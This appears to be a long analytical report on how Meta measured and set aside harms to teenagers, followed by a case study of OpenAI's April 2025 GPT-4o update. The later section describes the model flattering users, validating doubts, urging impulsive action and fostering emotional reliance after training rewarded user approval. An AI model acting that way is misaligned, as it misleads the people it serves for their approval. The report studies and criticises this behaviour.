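National trends can't reveal the harms that averages hide. Meta points out that the share of American teenagers with a major depressive episode fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, although social media use did not fall. But many things affect depression, and the national rate could fall while an app harmed some teenagers. A court case can establish that an app harmed one user, but not how many others it harmed. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that a Los Angeles jury decided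 in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing harm to one user. Both companies have appealed, according to Fortune (2026).

Following people over time provides better evidence. In 2022 Meta began a study of 4,000 teenagers that combined repeated surveys with activity logs. Such a study can compare how a girl feels in months when she sees many posts about thinness with how she feels in months when she sees few, so permanent differences between girls don't affect the result. But she might still be looking for such posts because she already feels bad. Christakis, who edits a journal of paediatric research, praised the design and said he had found no evidence that Meta had released any results.

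Instagram could answer the question with an experiment. It could find teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies and recommend fewer posts about thinness to a random half of them, without changing their search results. Suppose that after three months 60% of the comparison group still often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 50% of those recommended fewer such posts. Detecting this difference would take about 770 teenagers. In Meta's 2023–24 study, 19% of teenagers often felt bad about their bodies, so Instagram would need to survey about 4,000 to find that many.

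A small trial that Christakis describes took a similar approach by recruiting only vulnerable people, in this case 220 college students with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Researchers asked some of them to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. These students averaged 78 minutes a day, compared with 189 for the others, and reported less depression, anxiety and fear of missing out. They knew they were cutting down, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

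## Were the harms unmeasured, or measured and set aside?

A better metric prevents harm only if someone who can change the product acts on the result. In many of the best-documented cases, staff had already measured the harm. In the table, "overruled" means staff proposed a fix based on a measurement and managers rejected it.

| Harm | First known internal signal | Action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
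| Suicides broadcast on Facebook Live | After the 2016 launch | April 2025: under-16s need a parent's permission | Not measured before launch |
| Compulsive use of Facebook | 2017 | August 2026: default time limit for teenagers, under a settlement | Measured but absent from launch decisions |
| Self-harm posts on Instagram | 2018 | February 2019: stricter rules | Measured but absent from launch decisions |
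| Hostile posts favoured by the interaction score | 2018 | Spring 2020: partial repair | Measured and overruled |
| Parties and publishers posting more hostile material | Autumn 2018 | None known | Not measured |
| Misinformation favoured by the angry reaction | 2019 | September 2020: weight cut to zero | Measured and overruled |
| Children under 13 on Instagram | By 2019 | August 2026: stricter age checks, under a settlement | Not measured |
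| Anxiety about like counts | By 2020 | May 2021: option to hide them | Measured; reason for the decision unclear |
| Lower mood while using Facebook | 2020 | None: Meta ended the study | Measured in a pilot; result disputed |
| Unwanted sexual advances to teenagers | 2021 | 2024: default protections in Teen Accounts | Measured but apparently absent from launch decisions |
| Extreme videos on YouTube | Not public | January 2019: fewer recommendations | Unknown |

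In seven of these eleven cases, the company had measured the harm at least in part. The proportion across all harms is probably lower, because leaks and court orders can only reveal measurements that somebody made. Still, a missing metric was clearly the main problem in at most three cases, and the lack of one for children under 13 was partly a choice.

Much of the evidence on Facebook Live, compulsive use, self-harm and young children comes from Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the original version of the school districts' brief. It quotes internal documents and sworn testimony, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to quote. Meta replied that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms*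 (2025).

### How a finding loses force

#### Nobody owns the problem

In the summer of 2017, a data science intern at Facebook wrote an internal note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" His team surveyed 1,300 users, built a model from their answers and estimated that nearly 200,000 people could be called addicted. He emailed Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, to ask for a meeting. Mosseri later testified that he "can't meet with every intern that reaches out".

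Mosseri's answer is understandable, because the estimate was only about one in 10,000 of Facebook's roughly two billion users. But nobody had the job of checking the estimate. Later surveys, using different definitions, put problematic use at 3.1% and 12.5%.

Meta had a similar problem with accounts that might belong to children under 13. Lieff Cabraser's brief quotes staff who described a large backlog of these accounts, and a former employee who testified that Meta had assigned nobody to clear it. Another document called their removal "not a priority". This supports Béjar's testimony that Meta had no goals or metrics for detecting young children, although Meta did have some ways to find them.

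#### No launch depends on the result

In 2018 Meta estimated that 5.1 million people a day, 0.75% of daily users, saw content related to suicide or self-injury. In February 2019, after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, Instagram promised stricter rules. Nick Clegg wrote internally that year that he was "slightly shocked" by the gap between the company's public commitments and its actions.

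Instagram then launched Reels, its feed of short videos, to compete with TikTok. According to testimony in the brief, the software for detecting self-harm content worked very badly on short videos, and staff couldn't fix it before the launch. In the 2021 survey of bad experiences, 6.7% of respondents, and 8.4% of those aged 13 to 15, reported seeing self-harm, or threats of it, on Instagram in the previous seven days.

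These surveys show that Meta could measure the harm in the age group it most needed to protect, and Meta could have used that measurement in a launch rule. The surveys can't show how much of the exposure came from Reels.

Meta also checked individual changes to Reels. An internal slide listed more than 100 product launches in the first half of 2021 and recorded that 17 made safety worse. A former employee testified that Meta didn't test the launches in combination, and later saw that together they had made safety worse. Counting the 17 bad launches was useful, but automatically stopping any launch with a bad result would have protected more people.

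#### Growth comes first

Facebook rushed to launch Live in early 2016. Zuckerberg told staff to avoid notifying parents and teachers, warning that doing so would "probably ruin the product from the start". A former vice-president testified that launching live video was "a growth imperative" and that the company did not slow down to think through how people might misuse it. Meta later learned that teenagers had broadcast suicides and suicide attempts, a risk it could have investigated before launch.

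The brief also adds evidence to the dispute over whether Facebook had goals for time spent. A 2014 document listed a goal of increasing time spent by 5% in half a year, and Zuckerberg confirmed in a deposition that a 2016 document included a goal of 12%. Both goals predate his first testimony to Congress in 2018, so they don't prove that his denials were false when he made them.

A later planning document is harder to reconcile with the denials. The plaintiffs say it set these targets for Instagram:

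| Year | Daily users | Minutes per user | Total minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5 billion | 40 | 60 billion |
| 2026 | 1.95 billion | 46 | 90 billion |

The plan would raise total time on Instagram by half. Its figures could be forecasts, though, so the full document would help show whether teams had to reach them.

A harm metric has little effect if a growth goal can always outrank it. The clearest example is Facebook's decision in April 2020 to limit repairs to its interaction score. In another example, from Lieff Cabraser's brief, Meta could have used identity checks to find out which users were teenagers, but an internal document cited "the potential revenue impact" as a reason not to. Meta did use identity checks in the European Union to stop adults from pretending to be teenagers to avoid ads.

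Béjar told a federal jury in August 2026 that Meta's executives knew of "significant harms" to young people but repeatedly failed to make changes with a measurable effect (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*). Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had continuously improved its tools for protecting children.

#### Lawyers limit the research

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn testified that after his team heard that children using Meta's headsets in Germany had faced sexual demands, the company told the researchers to erase the evidence. The two also said that lawyers restricted what researchers could ask and record.

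Meta called the allegations nonsense. It said the whistleblowers had selectively leaked documents to create a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. Those approvals are good evidence against a total ban on such research, but weaker evidence about what lawyers allowed researchers to ask or keep.

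The allegation matters because deleting an answer can make it look as if a harm was never measured. US Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) alleges in a lawsuit that adults have used Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual-reality platform, to groom and exploit children, and that Meta rejected repeated internal proposals to protect young users. The number of children affected is hard to estimate without the kind of research Sattizahn and Savage described.

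### What makes a red line useful?

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, who became Instagram's head of safety and well-being in 2020, testified that she found a "17x" strike policy for accounts involved in sex trafficking, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta 'Lied to Congress' About Risks on Kids, Refused to Enforce Protections*. She said Meta would suspend an account only after its 17th violation of the rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation. Meta has said its current policy is to remove accounts as soon as someone flags them for sex trafficking. Her testimony is about the earlier policy, so both statements can be true.

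The 17-strike rule had some parts of a red line, namely a count of violations, a threshold and a specified consequence for reaching it. But the threshold was far too high for such serious violations, especially because Meta can count only the ones it detects. If it detected one in ten, an account would commit about 170 violations before Meta suspended it.

A low threshold can also punish innocent people. According to Lieff Cabraser's brief, Meta's software did not automatically delete posts it classified as sexualising children, at any level of confidence. Product managers considered changing this in 2021, but worried about false positives, the harsh penalties for users and a shortage of staff to handle appeals. The plaintiffs reply that Meta could have hired more staff. A company that sets a red line also has to pay for enforcement and appeals.

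A useful red line for a product launch has five parts: a metric, a threshold, a decision-maker, a deadline and a default action if nobody decides. Instagram could have applied one to the Reels launches of early 2021:

| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of users aged 13–15 who saw self-harm on Instagram in the past week, compared with a holdout that got none of the launches |
| Threshold | The launches stay only if the survey rules out a rise of one percentage point |
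| Decision-maker | A safety executive whose bonus doesn't depend on engagement; the chief executive can overrule only in writing |
| Deadline | Two weeks after the survey closes |
| Default action | If nobody decides in time, Instagram turns off the launches for users under 18 |

Testing the launches together makes small effects much easier to detect. If each of 100 launches raised the share of users who see self-harm by 0.02 percentage points, and the effects added up, the share would rise from 8.4% to 10.4%. By the formula given earlier for Instagram's survey, detecting one launch's effect would take about 30 million answers per group, while detecting the combined effect would take about 3,300.

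Under the stricter rule in the table, Instagram would need about 12,000 answers per group to give a harmless set of launches an 80% chance of passing. One harmless set in five would still fail, so after any failure Instagram would repeat the survey before removing the launches permanently. Teenagers would lose some new features in the meantime.

The default action is the most important part of a red line when managers disagree. In April 2020, staff had to persuade Zuckerberg to extend a repair, and without his approval the existing formula stayed in place. With a red line, the risky part of the formula would have been removed by default, and its supporters would have had to persuade him to keep it.

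But if a company sets its own red line, its managers could raise the threshold after seeing a bad result. To prevent this, the company could give the rule to an outside auditor before the test starts and publish any later changes.

### What the courts decided in 2026

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury awarded a total of $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who had sued Meta and YouTube (Fortune, 2026). A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children and misleading users about safety, and imposed a $375 million penalty (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). In August the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a fund to reduce harm to young people, bringing the New Mexico total to $942 million.

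The largest case, brought against Meta by a coalition of states, ended without a verdict. Before the trial began in Oakland on 18 August, Meta argued that the states had no proof that anyone living there was misled, according to NPR's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026). Eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its products, but admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that Meta set aside evidence of harm.

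The settlement also ended the public examination of that evidence. Zuckerberg never testified in the trial. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media said she would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

#### What Meta has to do

About $12 billion of the payment is guaranteed. The rest depends on competitors, including TikTok and YouTube, accepting similar restrictions and payments. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these changes for users under 18:

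- a default limit of two hours a day, falling to one hour if competitors accept similar terms
- a default block from midnight to 6am, expanding to 10pm to 7am on the same condition
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters
- an option to use a feed without personalised recommendations
- a response to 90% of reports of harmful content within six hours

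Only a parent can lift the time limit and the overnight block. These defaults should affect far more teenagers than optional controls do. According to Lieff Cabraser's brief, only 0.38% of young Instagram users were enrolled in parental supervision from November 2023 to March 2025. The optional feed is likely to have much less effect. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few users change their defaults and that a chronological feed is not the best alternative.

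The reporting target has a metric, a threshold and a deadline, but it measures Meta's response rather than harm. Béjar told Zuckerberg in 2021 that about 1% of people who had a bad experience reported it. If that were still true, Meta could meet the target by answering, within six hours, reports about fewer than one in 100 bad experiences.

#### Who checks the results

The consent judgment, the court order that puts the settlement into effect, also requires Meta to evaluate teenagers' exposure to harmful experiences. An independent auditor can examine Meta's raw data, internal documents and systems, and can talk to its staff (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The auditor can therefore check how Meta calculates a metric, including which users it surveyed and which answers it left out.

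If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general, who must keep the reports confidential, and the public gets a summary.

Jeff Allen welcomed the outside checks but told Bansal and Hendrix that parents probably won't see the data they need to decide whether the platform is safe for their children. Parents might read in a summary that Meta complied without learning that 13% of young teenagers still received unwanted advances each week. Publishing survey results by age, as Béjar has proposed, would solve much of this problem.

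Béjar wants the settlement to require results, not just tools. He said the level of harm "must be independently measured" and should reflect what young people experience. The terms California lists limit hours, notifications and features, but none sets a maximum share of teenagers who may receive unwanted advances or see self-harm. Without such a limit, Meta could make every required change without reducing the harm.

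Meta's obligations last ten years (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*), but the auditor will check compliance for only the first five (Fortune, 2026). After that, the states may have to rely more on Meta's own account of its results. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has called the settlement weaker than his state's result. But the states got an independent auditor, which New Mexico had failed to get (Swift, 2026, *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*).

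#### Objections to the settlement

Some critics think the settlement goes too far. Calvert reports the argument that several of its product changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. Because Meta agreed to them voluntarily, even users who lose access to lawful material may have no way to challenge them.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that some changes were reasonable, including the limits on notifications. She worries that age checks will make Meta collect more data about everyone, and that restrictions on sexual content could lead to censorship of information about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. A good metric for age checks would therefore include wrongly restricted adults and lost access to health information, as well as children the checks missed.

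Others call the deal regulatory capture through litigation, because the payment terms encourage Meta's competitors to accept rules that Meta negotiated. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked how teenagers might get around the controls and what would happen to those whose parents were unwilling or unable to supervise them, according to the Daily Journal. She approved the settlement the same day, saying she wouldn't prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

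The litigation has continued since August. Texas reached a separate agreement that brings Meta's potential payments to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own cases. International Business Times' *Meta and Snap Face Another High-Stakes Trial Over Alleged Harm* (2026) reports that the two companies faced another trial in late October over claims by a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old that features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling drove excessive use. The states' settlement doesn't address infinite scrolling.

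### Does liability discourage companies from measuring harm?

Internal research was important evidence against Meta. If a company pays more for a harm it knew about than for one it never studied, its lawyers have a reason to stop such research.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a feature causes serious harm. A study would cost $1 million, and fixing the harm would cost $30 million. If the harm exists and the company leaves it in place, it expects to pay $100 million if it knew and $20 million if it didn't. The table gives its expected total cost, assuming that a fix prevents any damages:

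| Choice | Higher damages only for known harm | Same damages for unstudied harm |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study | $4 million | $20 million |
| Study, and fix any harm | $7 million | $7 million |
| Study, but don't fix it | $21 million | $21 million |

Under the first rule, the company saves $3 million by not studying the harm, but under the second, studying and fixing it is by far the cheapest choice. A law that requires the study has a similar effect, because it removes the first row and leaves the company to choose between paying $7 million and $21 million.

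Real companies also have to weigh publicity, staff morale and users' trust. But some evidence suggests that Meta responded to legal risk in this way. Documents from the virtual-reality whistleblowers indicate that after Haugen's leak in 2021, Meta suggested that researchers on sensitive subjects describe their findings more vaguely or involve lawyers, which could keep their communications out of court. The Tennessee Attorney General also claims that Meta restricted internal access to alarming findings.

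Companies have a particularly clear incentive not to detect which users are children. The US law on children's online data mainly applies to a general service such as Instagram when the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so software that identified these children could create legal duties. An internal document from 2020, quoted in Lieff Cabraser's brief, records a leadership decision not to build such software. The decision is consistent with the incentive, but the quoted passage doesn't give the reason for it.

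There is also evidence against a general retreat from research. After Haugen's leak, Meta began its study of 4,000 teenagers in 2022 and later studied what vulnerable teenagers saw on Instagram. It ended Project Mercury in 2020, before the leak and the states' lawsuit, so the threat of those lawsuits can't explain every cancelled study. But Meta has apparently not released any results from the study of 4,000 teenagers, and fear of liability could lead a company to keep research secret without stopping it.

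Protecting companies from all liability for what they discover would let them study a harm, leave it in place and face no extra penalty. A narrower protection could cover a company that publishes a finding promptly and fixes the problem by a set deadline, but leave it liable if it does neither. Combined with required surveys, this would make it harder for companies to avoid learning about harms and give researchers a better chance of getting their findings used.

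## How did a flattering GPT-4o pass OpenAI's tests?

Much of the evidence about feeds came out through leaks and lawsuits years after the decisions, but OpenAI published its own account of a bad ChatGPT launch within about a week. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and users immediately complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one user jokingly asked for its opinion of a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

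This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such responses can do more harm than praise for a silly cafe. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

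### How approval became part of the training

A chatbot's model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue a document but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI then trains it on examples of ideal answers, which people or other models have written. The last stage is reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes answers to a prompt.
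2. OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals. A reward signal is a score for one quality, such as whether the answer is correct, safe or popular with users.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

The weights on the reward signals matter as much as the weights in a feed's ranking score. A feed's score determines which posts by other people are shown, while OpenAI's rewards change what the model writes.

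The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but an invented example shows what an added signal can do. Someone asks whether to put their savings into a cafe, and the model writes two answers:

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
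| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The candid answer scores higher on the main reward alone. Once the thumbs reward has more than half the weight of the main one, the flattering answer scores higher overall, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if the main reward hasn't changed. OpenAI believes something similar happened in April, when the combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

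Thumbs ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who hopes to hear that their cafe will succeed may give an honest answer a thumbs-down. People also click soon after reading, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In some cases, memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

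It is also unclear whether the April update was the first to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using this data for the first time after collecting it for years. But OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of teaching its models, so the update may have expanded an existing practice.

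### What each check found

OpenAI had several checks before a launch:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No launch-blocking problem reported |
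| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because none was part of the launch process | None |

The A/B test had the same weakness as Facebook's tests of its interaction score. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to help decide whether the new model was better. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on that measure. The side-by-side comparisons may not have helped much either, since people can prefer the more flattering of two answers.

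OpenAI calls the expert testing "vibe checks". The testers know its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, and those rules already discouraged sycophancy. But nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, in which dependence on a chatbot harms the user's life or other relationships. None of this research was yet part of the launch process.

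Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. They launched the model, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

OpenAI could have followed up on the unease by measuring flattery, which would have taken fairly little work. Staff could have written prompts for which a good answer disagrees with the user, then had people label whether each answer flattered the user, without knowing if it came from the old model or the new one. Suppose the old model flattered users in 10% of its answers and the new one in 15%. By the formula used earlier for Instagram's survey, detecting that difference would take about 680 answers from each model, and ten people could label them all in a few days. Anthropic, a competitor that makes the chatbot Claude, had already developed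 a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI reversed the update within days:

- Thursday 24 April: the release begins.
- Friday 25 April: the release is complete.
- Sunday 27 April: late at night, OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts to restore an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.
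- Tuesday 29 April: it publishes its first statement.
- Friday 2 May: it publishes the longer account.

In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

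The power to block a launch on human judgement directly addresses the April failure. It would be stronger as a fixed rule that names who decides and how many testers must object to stop a launch. Otherwise, managers under pressure to launch could dismiss objections one at a time, since testers might feel that almost any new model is slightly off.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This promise is less convincing because it would help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those who go on enjoying it.

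### Did return visits decide the launch?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

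Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users too extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. According to the Times, OpenAI then gave more weight to performance metrics than to the team's impressions.

OpenAI has confirmed only part of this:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
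| OpenAI launched despite some testers' doubts, because test users responded well | OpenAI's own account |
| Its A/B tests record "usage patterns" | OpenAI's own account |
| It pays attention to whether users return | A spokesperson, Hannah Wong |
| Test users returned to HH more often | Four employees |
| Return rates helped HH win | The Times's reporting |

Wong explained that a return visit "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This can be true, and the April versions were also meant to improve science, coding and memory, any of which might bring people back. But a higher return rate can't show which part of the update caused it. The Times's reporting is good evidence that OpenAI saw and valued the return rates, but weaker evidence that HH would have lost without them, because users also preferred its answers.

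### How the episode resembles a feed launch

Facebook's interaction score and the GPT-4o update have several things in common:

| | Facebook's score, 2018 | GPT-4o update, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval signal that became a target | Comments, reactions and reshares | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks |
| Short-term result | A slower fall in comments, and mostly more daily users | Users in a small test liked the model |
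| Human warning without a number | BuzzFeed's complaint, months after launch | Expert testers' doubts, before launch |
| First repair | More than two years after launch | Two days after launch |

OpenAI could move faster than Facebook partly because its own model wrote every reply, so it only had to switch models. Facebook's formula had changed what publishers and political parties chose to post, and changing it back wouldn't immediately have changed their habits. GPT-4o's flattery was also easy to recognise, while someone with a feed full of angry posts can't easily tell whether the formula or their friends are to blame.

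The main problem with OpenAI's A/B test was that it measured the wrong things. In one respect, A/B tests work better for chatbots than for social networks. The two groups affect each other much less, because ChatGPT's answer to one user doesn't normally depend on which version other users have.

Asking users what they liked would not have solved this, because a thumbs-up, unlike a click on a post, is already a user's stated opinion, and in this case those ratings favoured flattery.

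Within days, OpenAI's rollback removed the flattery that users were mocking in public, but a less conspicuous form of it stayed in the default model until August. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. It didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to the Times, GG was one of them. The company had also received a warning in March, when people wrote to Altman about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which they said understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

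### What developers have measured since

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores from fixed test prompts, where lower is better: 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's standard model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* describes GPT-4o's score as the percentage of its answers that were sycophantic. It also reports OpenAI's early measurements of real use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Sycophancy fell in both the fixed tests and real use, so a real improvement is likely, though OpenAI made both sets of measurements.

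OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance that October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The new test checks whether the model writes things that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment forbid. With help from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI had also updated its default model, reducing unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

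Like prevalence on Instagram, this counts bad messages rather than people in trouble. A lonely man could spend six hours a day with ChatGPT and receive only acceptable answers. To find him, a company has to look at users rather than individual answers. OpenAI partly did this after releasing GPT-5. It estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time.

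#### OpenAI's 2026 results

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for new ChatGPT models released that August, reports results on emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but readers can't use the card to compare the new models' sycophancy with GPT-5's.

For emotional reliance, OpenAI had software play difficult users in long conversations and checked every answer. The table gives the share of answers that broke its policies:

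| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

OpenAI designed these conversations to be hard, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It described the models as largely comparable except on self-harm, the only statistically significant result of the three. But the rate for emotional reliance more than tripled. Reliably detecting a rise of that size would take about 480 unrelated answers from each model, and more if the answers come from the same conversations. The rise may therefore have missed significance only because the test was too small.

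OpenAI launched the model anyway because it saw no increase in bad answers on any of these subjects in a live test with real users. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two tests gave different results. The launch is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches based on proxy measurements even when A/B tests look good. But its reasoning was better than in April 2025, because this time the live test counted bad answers and not just approval.

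Such a test has to be very large. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of those that go badly doubles from 1% to 2%. Bad conversations would rise from 10 to 20 in every million, and detecting that increase would take about 2.4 million conversations in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for a test of that size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the newer model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests designed for users under 18. Those tests also use unusually difficult conversations, so they don't measure how often teenagers encounter the problem.

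#### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Measuring both is sensible, because a company could otherwise reduce flattery by making its chatbot criticise everything. Anthropic found that the larger Claude Opus 5 had results on user wellbeing comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

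Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The 9% isn't comparable with GPT-5's scores because the companies used different conversations and methods.

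Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), reports tests of content safety, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals, but none specifically for sycophancy or emotional reliance. Google also tested for harmful manipulation and found that the model had some ability to influence people's beliefs and behaviour, though below its alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind (2026), this test is meant to track models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs in ways that lead to severe harm. A sycophantic chatbot can do harm by leaving a false belief unchanged, which such a test could miss.

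Google said its earlier Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy". *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) quotes this claim but gives no figure for it. It also cites a study by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that found Gemini 1.5 the least sycophantic of 11 models. Gemini 1.5 is much older than Google's current models, so the result is weak evidence about them.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

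OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to GPT-4o. Others told OpenAI that they preferred its warmth or needed more time to move their creative work to a new model.

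The protests came while OpenAI was trying to grow. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

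On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Outside developers could still build products with GPT-4o. Silberling (2026) noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

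Users protested again, complaining that the replacement, GPT-5.2, had a colder personality (Fortune, 2026). Fortune estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be about 800,000.

The group is more important than its small percentage makes it look, because people who deliberately chose an old model every day probably included some of those most attached to it. Since everyone was going to lose GPT-4o anyway, OpenAI could have withdrawn it from a randomly chosen half of them a month before the rest, then asked both halves about their mood, their sleep and the time they spent with other people. The comparison would have shown whether losing the model left people worse off after a month or whether the distress soon passed, although their expectations could have affected their answers, as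 in the experiments on quitting Facebook.

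## What does chatbot use do to people over weeks and months?

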